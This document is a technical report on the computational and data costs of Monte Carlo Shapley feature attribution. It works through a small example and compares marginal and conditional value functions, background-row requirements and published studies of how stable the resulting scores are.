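# The cost of Monte Carlo Shapley estimation: data requirements and computational burden in feature attribution

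## What does a Shapley attribution compute, and what must be evaluated to get it?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a model by giving each input variable, or feature, a signed number for how much it raised or lowered that prediction. For example, a bank can use it to see how much income, age and debt each changed an applicant's credit score.

Attribution takes almost no computation for a linear model. If the model multiplies a variable by a coefficient, that variable's contribution is the coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, regardless of the other variables' values. In tree ensembles and neural networks, the effect of one variable depends on the values of the rest. Shapley attribution handles these cases with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. By definition, it requires data to fill in the variables it treats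 as unknown, as well as model predictions. The number of predictions doubles with each added variable if the scores are computed exactly.

### From players to variables

Shapley introduced the rule in *A value for n-person games* (1953) to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a process in which players arrive one at a time, in random order, and each earns whatever their arrival adds. Suppose a landlord owns a cornfield and some peasants own only their labour. A landlord who arrives after three peasants adds the whole crop that the three can grow, while a peasant who arrives before the landlord adds nothing. Each player's value is the average of these additions over all possible orders.

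Applying the Shapley value to a model requires assigning a value to each group of variables. Let M be the number of variables. A coalition S is a subset of them whose actual values the method keeps, while it treats the others as absent. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the variables in S are known.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so one usually fills in the absent values from background data, which consists of B rows of ordinary inputs, often taken from the training set. For each row, one overwrites the coalition's variables with their values from the input being explained, leaves the rest of the row unchanged, and runs the model. The average of the B predictions is v(S). Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, call the resulting scores marginal Shapley values, because the absent values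 come from their marginal distribution, regardless of the known ones. A conditional value function would take the known values into account, but it is much harder to estimate. "Marginal" has an unrelated meaning in the term "marginal contribution", which is the change in v when variable i joins a coalition S, or v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

### The formula and its axioms

The Shapley value of variable i is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to every coalition that lacks it:

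φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of variables in S. The weights look arbitrary until one goes back to the players arriving in random order. Write Pᵢ for the set of variables that come before i in a given order. Then the same quantity is

φᵢ = (1 / M!) × Σ over all M! orders of [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

Sarpong and Commey (2026) link the two with a counting argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining variables in (M − |S| − 1)! ways after it. So the variables preceding i are exactly those in S in |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! of the M! orders, and that fraction is the weight of S. With three variables, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single-variable coalitions, and 1/3 for the pair.

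The case for this average over any other rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(all variables) − v(no variables).
- Symmetry: two variables that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a variable that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

No other rule satisfies all four. (Shapley's original list had three. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Shapley value*, states them, the efficiency axiom is broad enough to cover the dummy case too.)

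Efficiency is the property that users of attribution notice. The value v is the model's prediction when every variable is known and the average prediction over the background rows when none is. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between these two predictions. This is because, in the order form, each variable's contribution along any single order starts where the previous one ended, so the contributions add up to v(all variables) − v(no variables).

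The uniqueness holds only for a given v. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of v as often the most consequential one in the procedure, and the axioms provide no guidance on it.

### Why all the subsets?

To detect redundancy between variables, a method has to hide them in combination, and M variables have 2^M combinations. Hiding one variable at a time and measuring how far the prediction moves takes less computation but misses this redundancy. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the expression 1 OR 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the answer at 1, so both values score zero, although together they determine the result. If each hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected answer with both hidden is 3/4. The Shapley value divides the remaining 1/4 equally, giving each input 1/8.

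Chen and colleagues credit that 2010 paper with first connecting Shapley values to the explanation of models. In earlier work, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had retrained the classifier on each subset of variables, which takes more computation, ties the explanation to the learning algorithm, and requires the original training set. The 2010 paper instead fills in the absent values, which leaves the model unchanged and moves the computation from training to prediction. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, their 2013 follow-up, treats classification and regression models together, which their earlier papers had covered separately. It also lets the absent values follow any distribution in which the variables are independent, whereas the 2010 paper had assumed a uniform one.

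*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the name most practitioners know. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods shared the same additive form, a base value plus one score per variable. They proved that, within that form, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable, including that the base value and scores sum to the prediction. They defined v by a conditional expectation, then approximated it with the marginal expectation to make it computable.

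### A worked example

In this example, we explain the prediction of the model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), which is 3. The background data are two rows, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Each cell in the middle columns shows the input produced by overwriting a background row, and the model's prediction for that input.

| Variables kept | Rest from (0, 0, 0) | Rest from (0, 1, 1) | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
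| none | (0, 0, 0) → 0 | (0, 1, 1) → 1 | 0.5 |
| x1 | (1, 0, 0) → 2 | (1, 1, 1) → 3 | 2.5 |
| x2 | (0, 1, 0) → 0 | (0, 1, 1) → 1 | 0.5 |
| x3 | (0, 0, 1) → 0 | (0, 1, 1) → 1 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2 | (1, 1, 0) → 2 | (1, 1, 1) → 3 | 2.5 |
| x1, x3 | (1, 0, 1) → 2 | (1, 1, 1) → 3 | 2.5 |
| x2, x3 | (0, 1, 1) → 1 | (0, 1, 1) → 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | (1, 1, 1) → 3 | (1, 1, 1) → 3 | 3 |

Variable x1 adds 2 to every coalition it joins, so its score is 2 whatever the weights. Variable x2 adds nothing to the empty coalition or to {x1}, but it adds 0.5 to {x3} (from 0.5 to 1) and to {x1, x3} (from 2.5 to 3). Its score is 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The order form gives the same score faster. x2 adds 0.5 when it arrives after x3, which happens in three of the six orders, and otherwise adds nothing. By symmetry, x3 also scores 0.25. The total is 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, which equals the prediction of 3 minus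 the average prediction of 0.5, as the efficiency property requires.

Hiding one variable at a time from the full set would have given 2, 0.5 and 0.5, a total of 3. This total counts the joint effect of x2 and x3 twice, whereas the same procedure omitted the joint effect in the OR example.

The example also helps show why the axioms allow only one attribution. Subtracting the starting value of 0.5 from every line of the table leaves the sum of two simple games. The first has value 2 whenever x1 is present, and the second has value 0.5 only when x2 and x3 are both present; otherwise each has value 0. In the first game, x1 receives the full 2. In the second, x1 is a dummy and receives nothing, while symmetry and efficiency require x2 and x3 to split the 0.5 equally. By additivity, each feature's attribution is the sum of what it receives in the two games, which is 2 for x1 and 0.25 each for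 x2 and x3. The uniqueness proof relies mainly on the fact that any value function can be broken up in this way.

### Counting the predictions

The table has eight coalitions and two background rows, so filling it took 8 × 2 = 16 predictions. The same multiplication works in general. Call one computation of v(S) a coalition evaluation, and let T be the number of coalition evaluations for each input. Then

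predictions = inputs explained × T × B

For an exact computation, T is 2^M. The full coalition has no absent values, so it needs only one prediction, and v(no variables) is the same for every input, so it can be computed once and stored. These savings apply to only two of the 2^M coalitions. Storing predictions would have saved more in the toy example, where the 16 predictions involve only eight distinct inputs because every variable is 0 or 1. Repeats are rare with real-valued measurements.

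Even a small problem with ten variables, 100 background rows and 1,000 inputs to explain requires 1,000 × 1,024 × 100, or about 102 million, predictions. At one millisecond each, run one after another, they would take a little over 28 hours. This formula applies to methods that treat the model as a black box. An algorithm that uses the internal structure of a particular kind of model can avoid most of these predictions. A conditional value function may require additional work before the first prediction.

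### Two places for chance to enter

An exact Shapley value averages over both the coalitions (or orders) and the values that stand in for absent variables. Monte Carlo estimation can replace either or both of these full averages with the average of a random sample. Chen and colleagues classify 24 published algorithms in much the same way, by how they remove variables and how they handle the number of coalitions.

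Štrumbelj and Kononenko had to sample both the orders and the absent values. In their 2010 formulation, v(S) averages over every possible combination of absent values, so ten absent variables with ten possible values each would take ten billion predictions for one coalition. An existing algorithm for games drew random orders, but that alone would not have reduced the number of predictions per coalition. They therefore drew an order and a row of values together. Each draw takes two predictions, on inputs that differ only in the variable under study, and the average difference over many draws estimates that variable's score. In the identity, m draws for each of M variables give T = 2mM with B = 1.

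Sampling background rows and sampling orders produce separate errors, as the three-variable example shows. Suppose an analyst evaluates all eight coalitions but uses only one background row. The scores are 2, 0.5 and 0.5 with (0, 0, 0), and 2, 0 and 0 with (0, 1, 1). The correct scores are the average of the two sets, so either row alone puts x2 off by 0.25, an error which evaluating every coalition does not remove. Now suppose the analyst uses both rows but draws only one order. Variable x2 then gets 0.5 if x3 comes earlier and 0 if it comes later. The error is again 0.25, and adding background rows would not remove it.

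Drawing one order and one row together is even noisier. The contribution of x2 is then 1 in one of four equally likely cases and 0 in the other three, so a single draw has a variance of 0.1875, compared with 0.0625 when only the order is random and 0.0625 when only the row is. The remaining third of the variance arises because the effect of the order depends on the row. However, each draw takes little compute, and because each uses a new row, more draws reduce both the error from sampling orders and the error from sampling rows.

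Chen and colleagues report that practitioners often use a moderate number of rows from the training or test data as the background set. When this set is fixed, evaluating more coalitions brings the estimate closer to the exact Shapley values for those rows. If the rows represent the data poorly, the estimate still converges, but to inaccurate scores.

Checking efficiency does not reveal either problem. The single-row scores above sum to 3 and 2, the correct totals for average predictions of 0 and 1. The scores from any single order over both rows sum to 2.5, which is also correct. An estimator that handles each variable separately, like that of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, can miss the total by chance, but one that uses whole orders always matches it, however few it draws.

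## Why does the estimator need training data or the input distribution?

The Shapley formula doesn't specify how to compute v(S), which requires choosing what values the model receives in place of absent variables. Taking these values from background rows, as in the three-variable example, is one of several methods, which differ widely in how much data they need.

### Four ways to leave a variable out

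The least demanding rule fills in every absent value from a fixed baseline, a single reference input such as all zeros or all averages. Each coalition evaluation then takes one prediction, and the user needs no data beyond the reference point. However, that point is hard to choose. A 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a linear model of height, weight and gender with an all-zeros baseline. A man's gender scores 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions.

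An average baseline removes that problem but represents a person who is half male and half female. A nonlinear model's prediction at the average input also generally differs from its average prediction. In the three-variable example, the two rows average to (0, 0.5, 0.5), where the model predicts 0.25, but its average prediction is 0.5. With that baseline, x2 and x3 score 0.375 each, up from 0.25.

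The marginal value function, used throughout the worked example, needs background rows but not their labels. Copying the absent values together from one row preserves the dependencies among them but breaks their link to the known values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight Shapley formulations for fraud and risk models, including two cruder variants that need less information about the inputs. One draws absent values uniformly from a box, which requires only each variable's range. The other draws each absent variable separately from its own distribution, which also breaks the dependencies among the absent values.

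The conditional value function draws values for the absent features from their distribution given the known ones. Each coalition needs its own conditional distribution, so the estimator in effect needs a model of the whole joint distribution.

The last rule is to retrain the model for each coalition, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did at first. This requires all the training data, including the outcomes. If every retrained model were optimal, its prediction would equal the conditional expectation. Real models are not optimal, and Chen and colleagues object that the scores then describe a collection of loosely related models instead of the one the user wanted explained.

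### Why conditioning uses up data

In the three-variable example, the background rows are (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The marginal v({x2}) averages over both rows and equals 0.5. Conditioning on x2 = 1 leaves only the second row, where the model predicts 1, so the conditional v({x2}) is 1. No row has x1 = 1, so the conditional v({x1}) is undefined until the analyst makes an assumption about x2 and x3, for instance that they are independent of x1.

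Larger data sets also run out of matching rows, but at larger coalitions. In 1,000 rows of ten independent yes/no variables, each evenly split, about 31 rows match a given input on five of the variables, and about two match on nine. With continuous measurements, matches can run out with even one variable. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which almost nobody else in the data will share. Accepting heights within 0.025 feet recovers some rows, but this requires a definition of similarity, and the matches still run out as the coalition grows.

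Most methods therefore fit something to the data. The simplest assumes that the inputs follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The expected values of the absent variables A, given the known values x_S, are then

E[x_A | x_S] = μ_A + Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

If two standardised variables are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, observing one at value a moves the expected value of the other to ρa. The same estimated means and covariance matrix can be used for every coalition. For ten variables, that requires 10 means and 55 variances and covariances, which can often be estimated from a few hundred rows. If the data are far from Gaussian, the resulting estimates can be badly biased. A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption by keeping each variable's observed distribution and using the Gaussian form only for the dependence between variables. Generative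 methods drop the assumption altogether and train decision trees or a neural network to produce plausible absent values from the known ones.

All of these methods generate samples to feed to the model, but regression avoids this step. The conditional expectation is the prediction that minimises mean squared error, so any regression that predicts the model's output f(x) from the variables in S estimates v(S). One can fit a separate regression for each coalition, or a single one that also takes an indicator of the absent variables as input. Unlike retraining, this approach fits the model's predictions rather than the real outcomes, so it explains the model in use and needs no labels.

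### How well the estimates work

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, compared these approaches by extending an earlier benchmark. They first simulated eight Gaussian variables with four levels of dependence, fitted a model to 1,000 rows and explained 250 inputs. Because they knew the distribution, they could compute the true scores. The methods that assumed a Gaussian or nearly Gaussian distribution did best, as expected when that assumption is correct. Their accuracy fell notably when the data instead came from the skewed, heavy-tailed Burr distribution.

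They also tested TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. It takes a table of data as context and makes predictions without further training, so it can be used instead of fitting a separate regression for each coalition. In the simulation it was the most accurate of the regression methods, and its fastest version took 64 seconds on a graphics processor.

The true scores are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen instead measured the squared difference between the full prediction and the estimated v(S), averaged over coalitions and test inputs. The table compares marginal sampling with the most accurate method on each data set.

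| Data set | M | Training rows | Error with marginal sampling | Lowest error | Method with lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous variables | 7 | 3,133 | 8.679 | 1.135 | TabPFN |
| Abalone, all variables | 8 | 3,133 | 9.144 | 1.142 | TabPFN |
| Diabetes | 10 | 332 | 0.196 | 0.125 | TabPFN |
| Wine | 11 | 1,349 | 0.145 | 0.071 | random forests |
| Adult (income) | 14 | 30,000 | 0.041 | 0.026 | boosted trees |

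The gap is largest for Abalone, a data set of shellfish measurements whose continuous variables have an average correlation of 0.89. The plain Gaussian method closes most of this gap with little effort, reaching 1.349 on the continuous variables. On Diabetes, fitting a linear regression for each coalition took 1.9 seconds in total and came within 0.001 of the best result. Conditional values can therefore take little computation when there are few variables and their relationships are simple.

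For the Adult dataset, with 14 variables and 16,384 coalitions, Olsen and Christensen report that TabPFN took three days and a tree-based alternative took 35, although only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor. TabPFN saves the training time, but it still needs a table of inputs, with the model's predictions for them, as context.

The true conditional expectation minimizes this error measure, so marginal sampling has a larger error whenever the variables are dependent in a way that matters to the model. The error of 8.679 on Abalone therefore means that marginal values approximate conditional values poorly on that dataset. Whether anyone should want conditional values is a separate dispute.

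### Marginal or conditional?

Sources disagree about which version is standard. Olsen and Christensen call the conditional version standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal version the most common. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal version.

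*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal version, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation, is the right quantity, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

They treat the model as a causal system in which the inputs cause the output. An input here is the number that enters the computer, not the property of the world it records. Overwriting one input leaves the others unchanged, even if the corresponding quantities in the world vary together. The absent inputs should therefore keep their joint distribution, without any adjustment for the known values. This gives the marginal value function, which requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

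Marginal and conditional Shapley values differ for a model that returns x1 and ignores x2 when the two features always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the prediction exceeds its average by 0.5. Marginal values attribute all of this to x1, while conditional values attribute 0.25 to each feature because knowing x2 reveals x1. The conditional values still satisfy the dummy axiom, which applies to the value function v, because x2 changes v under the conditional definition. None of Shapley's axioms requires a feature that the model f ignores to score zero.

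The three-variable example is an exception to Sarpong and Commey's claim that the two value functions yield different Shapley values whenever the variables are not independent. If x1 is independent of the others, conditioning raises both v({x2}) and v({x3}) from 0.5 to 1, but the two variables remain interchangeable and still score 0.25 each. If the model were 2·x1 + x2, x2 and x3 would score 0.5 and 0 under the marginal rule, but 0.25 each under the conditional one.

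The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on predictions for inputs that could not occur. In the worked example, x2 and x3 are equal in both background rows but differ in four of the sixteen inputs. In a medical model, the equivalent might be a patient with a very low weight and a very high body mass index. The model was not trained on such patients, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary, but the average still includes those predictions.

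Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose, and they support each side with an experiment. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's variables by their scores. They then replaced up to ten variables, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model, setting a variable to its average moves the output by exactly the marginal score βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the distance from the average. The experiment mostly confirms that marginal scores describe what the model does with its inputs.

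The second experiment used the model only to learn about biology. It combined real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The researchers first fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal scores also spread credit when the researchers used an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated variables, so part of the advantage of conditional scores came from the choice of model.

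In a third case, the same team used health-survey data on 25,535 people to train a model of five-year mortality without body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some of the credit because it was correlated with variables such as waist circumference. This is an error for someone debugging the model, but it is useful to an auditor who suspects that a model reconstructs a protected characteristic from other variables. A simpler analysis of correlations might reveal the same thing.

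Chen, Janizek and colleagues consider marginal values the best choice for most applications, where the aim is to explain the model. Monitoring adds a practical reason to prefer them. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) point out in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* that an anomalous input usually lies outside the distribution of the training data, and they consider it unrealistic to approximate a conditional distribution there. Conditional estimates are therefore least reliable for the inputs that an operator most wants explained. They also take more work to compute, and are less suitable than marginal values when the operator wants to know which readings moved the model's output.

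### When the user has only the model

Even marginal values need background rows, and some users have none. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, distinguish three levels of access. In the white-box setting, the user has the model's internals and its training data, and in the grey-box setting only the internals. In the doubly black-box setting, the user has neither and can only query the model for predictions. Their example is a system that predicts a building's energy consumption. Different vendors supply the parts, often with proprietary technology, so the building's owner may own the system without knowing how the model works or what data went into it.

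Idé and Abe then sort six attribution methods by what they require. Three need training data:

- Shapley values.
- The Z-score, which measures how far each input lies from its own average.
- Expected integrated gradients, which add up the model's slope along the line from a reference point to the input and average the result over many reference points.

Three of the attribution methods compared need neither training data nor the input distribution. LIME fits a linear model to predictions at random points near the input. Ordinary integrated gradients use a single reference point, which the user must choose. The third method is likelihood compensation, proposed in the paper that compares them.

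Shapley values fall in the first group because v(S) averages over the input distribution P(x), which is usually approximated with the training data. Idé and Abe call their version conditional, but in their formulas the distribution of the absent variables does not depend on the known values, so it is the marginal version in this report's terms. Their objection therefore applies to the less demanding of the two versions.

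Idé and Abe show that Shapley scores nearly vanish when background rows are generated as in LIME, by adding small random changes to the input being explained, so this method cannot replace training data. By efficiency, the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background rows. If every background row lies close to the input, that average is close to the prediction, and the sum is close to zero. The individual scores are also close to zero, since replacing a value with an almost identical one barely changes v. If the random changes are independent, with mean zero and a small variance η, Idé and Abe's second-order expansion gives variable i a score of approximately −(η/2) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ². The score therefore shrinks in proportion to η and depends on the curvature of the model, not on how much the variable contributed to the prediction.

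A Shapley value measures a difference from the background, so a background drawn from close around the input can leave no difference to measure. Suppose the background for the three-variable model, 2·x1 + x2·x3, consists of independent, symmetric noise around the input (1, 1, 1). The model's average output is then 3 whichever variables the method fixes at 1, so every score is exactly zero.

This argument rules out one substitute, and Idé and Abe's classification is stricter than the method requires. A Shapley value with a fixed baseline belongs in the same category as integrated gradients, because neither needs training data. The marginal version needs a sample of relevant inputs, but that sample need not be the vendor's training data.

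### What can replace the training data?

The three-variable example shows how much the choice of replacement values for absent features matters. In the table, only the source of these values changes, while the model and the explained input (1, 1, 1) stay the same.

| Source of absent values | Average prediction | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both background rows | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
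| Baseline (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Baseline (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Symmetric noise around (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every line satisfies the Shapley axioms for its own value function. What varies is the comparison.

With a baseline, the scores explain why the prediction differs from the prediction at one chosen point. This comparison may be sensible in an industrial system, because a building or a pump often has a documented normal operating state, and an engineer may well prefer a comparison with that state to one with an average over all seasons and loads. Without such a state, the choice of baseline is arbitrary but still affects the scores. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the scores from an all-zeros baseline did not align with those from data-based backgrounds.

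Takeishi and Kawahara explain anomaly scores instead of predictions, and their method chooses the reference automatically. They define v(S) as the lowest anomaly score reachable near the input when the variables in S keep their values and the others can change. If that score is still high, the variables in S are enough to make the input anomalous. Computing an explanation requires only the input and the scoring function, although that function must already have been trained on normal data. To avoid a separate minimisation for every coalition, they solve M + 1 minimisation problems and average the solutions to approximate the rest. Solving these problems requires the gradient of the anomaly score, which a user who can only query the model would have to estimate from many additional predictions.

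A user without real data can generate synthetic rows from an assumed distribution. If the user knows only the range of each variable, they can sample uniformly, but this gives implausible combinations of values as much weight as common ones. In the table, uniform sampling lowers the score of x1 from 2 to 1, because x1 was 0 in both real rows, while the synthetic rows treat all values up to 1 as equally likely. More information allows better synthetic rows. A vendor who will not release the training data might still release means and covariances, which are enough to generate Gaussian rows, or a generative model fitted to the data. With a generative model, the vendor needs the data instead of the user, and the user has no good way to check how well the model fits.

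Logged production inputs are usually the best substitute for training data. A user who asks for an explanation has at least one input, and a monitoring system receives new ones all the time. In one of Idé and Abe's examples, a daily score uses 24 hourly measurements. Storing these inputs gives the user background rows without access to the training data. Chen and colleagues accept test data as a background set, and logged inputs are much like test data if the system operates under the same conditions as during training. The user could also fit a conditional estimate by regression, using the same rows and the model's predictions for them.

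Using logs changes the comparison from the training population to the system's recent operation, which may be what an operator wants. But a newly installed system has no log, and one that started in June has no winter data, so every cold day in December will look exceptional. The log may also contain the fault that the operator wants to explain. If a share ε of the logged rows already has the faulty value, the logged average moves towards that value, and in a linear model the marginal score shrinks to (1 − ε) times what it would be with a fault-free log. A sensor that has been stuck for half of the logged period therefore gets half the score it should, and the score shrinks further the longer the fault goes unnoticed. Restricting the log to periods of confirmed normal operation avoids this problem, provided that someone can identify those periods.

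## How much background data is enough?

*Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), an analysis of the background signal in a Hubble Space Telescope detector, cites the SHAP documentation for a usual range of 100 to 1,000 background rows. The study used 250 because more rows took considerably more computation without making its results more reliable. However, even 1,000 rows can be too few to rank the reasons behind a single prediction.

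### Four times the rows for half the error

In the three-variable example, the scores computed with both background rows were the average of the scores computed with each row alone. The same holds for any background, because Shapley scores are weighted sums of values of v, and each value is an average over rows. *EMS Coreset* (2026), a paper on replacing a data set with a few representative rows, relies on this property.

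If the rows are a random sample, each score is an ordinary sample mean. Let σ be the standard deviation of a variable's single-row scores. The sum of B independent draws has variance Bσ², so their average has variance σ²/B and a standard error of

σ / √B

Suppose the two rows in the example stand for two equally common operating states, and an analyst draws B rows at random. The score for variable x2 is 0.5 against (0, 0, 0) and 0 against (0, 1, 1), so the standard deviation σ of its score is 0.25. Evaluating each of the eight coalitions takes B predictions.

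| Background rows B | Standard error of x2's score | Relative to the score of 0.25 | Predictions per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 | 20% | 200 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 10% | 800 |
| 400 | 0.0125 | 5% | 3,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 1% | 80,000 |

A standard error of e takes (σ/e)² background rows, so halving the error takes four times as many predictions, and going from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) cite 100 points for a 10% error and 10,000 for 1% as typical of random sampling. Those figures hold when σ is about as large as the score itself, as it is for x2. But σ differs between variables and between inputs. Variable x1, for example, scores 2 against either row, so its σ is zero and one row is enough.

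The computational burden becomes serious with more variables. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained a credit model's predictions for 9,000 borrowers, using ten variables, all 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows. This required about 922 million predictions and took roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor. At the same speed, halving the background error would take four days, and halving it again would take 16. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, give the same two rates for direct computation. They draw a row and a coalition together for each sample, which avoids pairing every row with every coalition.

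Averaging scores over more inputs does not reduce the error from a background sample that all the inputs share. In a linear model, if the background average of a variable with coefficient βᵢ is 0.1 too high, the variable's score is off by −0.1βᵢ for every input.

### More rows from the wrong source

The square-root law describes the error from using a small sample of the right distribution. Drawing rows from the wrong distribution causes a separate error, which adding more of those rows does not reduce.

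Suppose the two operating states are equally common over a year, but the log covers a season in which 90% of the rows are (0, 0, 0). The score of x2 converges to 0.45 instead of 0.25. Increasing the sample from 100 rows to 10,000 reduces the standard error from 0.015 to 0.0015 but leaves the error of 0.2 unchanged.

For a user who wanted a comparison with that season alone, 0.45 would be correct, and some methods narrow the background on purpose. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) uses a weighted cosine similarity to choose a separate background of similar rows for each anomaly. An unusual reading on a hot afternoon would then be compared with other hot afternoons instead of the whole year. Similar rows also tend to give similar single-row scores, which lowers σ and the number of rows needed. But the scores shrink as the background becomes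 more similar to the input, so a smaller standard error does not necessarily mean a smaller relative error.

*RelShap* (2026) describes another kind of selection, which excludes filled-in inputs that fall outside the region where real data lie. A classifier determines where that region ends, so the scores may depend on how good the classifier is.

### How much do real scores vary?

In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 31,442 intensive-care admissions to predict which patients would die, then explained its predictions for another 13,476. They varied the background from 100 to 1,000 rows, drawing 100 random backgrounds at each size and recomputing all the scores for each one.

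Under the square-root law, the variance should fall tenfold when the background data grows from 100 to 1,000 rows. The variance of the age scores, summed over patients, fell from 153 to 11, and the total for all 21 variables fell about thirteenfold. The reduction for individual variables ranged from fivefold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium. The law therefore holds roughly for the total and less well for single variables.

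The reported variance for platelet count looks too large for exact Shapley values. An exact Shapley value for a predicted probability lies between -1 and 1 when computed against a single row, so averaging over 100 random rows limits its standard deviation across backgrounds to 0.1. The reported variance implies a typical standard deviation of about 0.16 per patient. Yuan and colleagues computed their scores with DeepExplainer, a fast approximation for neural networks, which probably added some of the instability. Their study is therefore better evidence for how the error falls with B than for how large it is.

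They also ranked the variables by their total absolute scores over all patients, split each ranking into quarters, and compared the rankings from different backgrounds. The average overlap between matching quarters rose from 0.87 with 100 rows to 0.92 with 1,000, where 1 means identical membership. A stricter measure, which checks whether neighbouring variables keep their order, was lower, rising from 0.43 to 0.64. The top and bottom of the ranking varied less than the middle.

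Coarse rankings of this kind need relatively few rows. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of slag-based binders, compared backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows over ten train–test splits. The average absolute scores and the rankings barely changed. This may be because much of the error in the background average cancels in the average absolute score. In the linear model, a background average that is slightly too high shrinks the scores of inputs above it and enlarges those of inputs below it.

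No such cancellation occurs when a bank explains to one borrower why it refused a loan. Hwang and colleagues explained each borrower's prediction five times, keeping the model fixed and drawing a new random background each time. They used KernelSHAP, which recovers Shapley values from a regression on coalitions of variables. With ten variables it could evaluate every coalition, so the background was the main source of variation. For a transformer network with 100 background rows, two runs disagreed about the most important variable in 43% of comparisons and about the top three in 49%. With 1,600 rows, they still disagreed about the top three in 19% of comparisons.

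The scores themselves changed little. Across the models tested on these data, the distance between the scores from 100 random rows and those from the full training set averaged 0.006 to 0.010 on the probability scale, counting all ten variables together. Only 6.7% of the borrowers had defaulted, and many of the scores were probably small and close together, so a slight error could change their order. For this data set, 100 rows were enough to estimate a contribution to within about one percentage point, but even 1,600 were too few to identify the top three reasons reliably.

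### The bootstrap evidence against Shapley values

Idé and Abe found much worse instability in Boston Housing, a data set of 506 districts with 13 variables. They chose a district where a random forest predicted house prices badly, and computed its scores using ten bootstrap samples, each of 100 rows drawn with replacement from the training data. For the average number of rooms, the standard deviation of the score was larger than the score. They called that score untrustworthy and reported that using 200 rows did not change their observations.

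This result is consistent with the square-root law. Doubling the rows should lower the standard deviation by only 29%, which would be hard to see because a standard deviation estimated from ten samples has an uncertainty of about 24%. Some of the variation may also have come from the random orders in which Idé and Abe added the variables, and more rows would not remove that part. However, expected integrated gradients also varied widely, and they do not use random orders.

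Measuring the error relative to the score also exaggerates the problem, because any error looks large next to a score near zero. The district has a typical number of rooms, so rows with more rooms and rows with fewer can push the score in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. If the standard deviation equals the score at 100 rows, reducing the relative error to 10% would take 10,000 rows, about 25 times as many as the training set contains. A user who only needs to know that the number of rooms mattered little could use far fewer rows.

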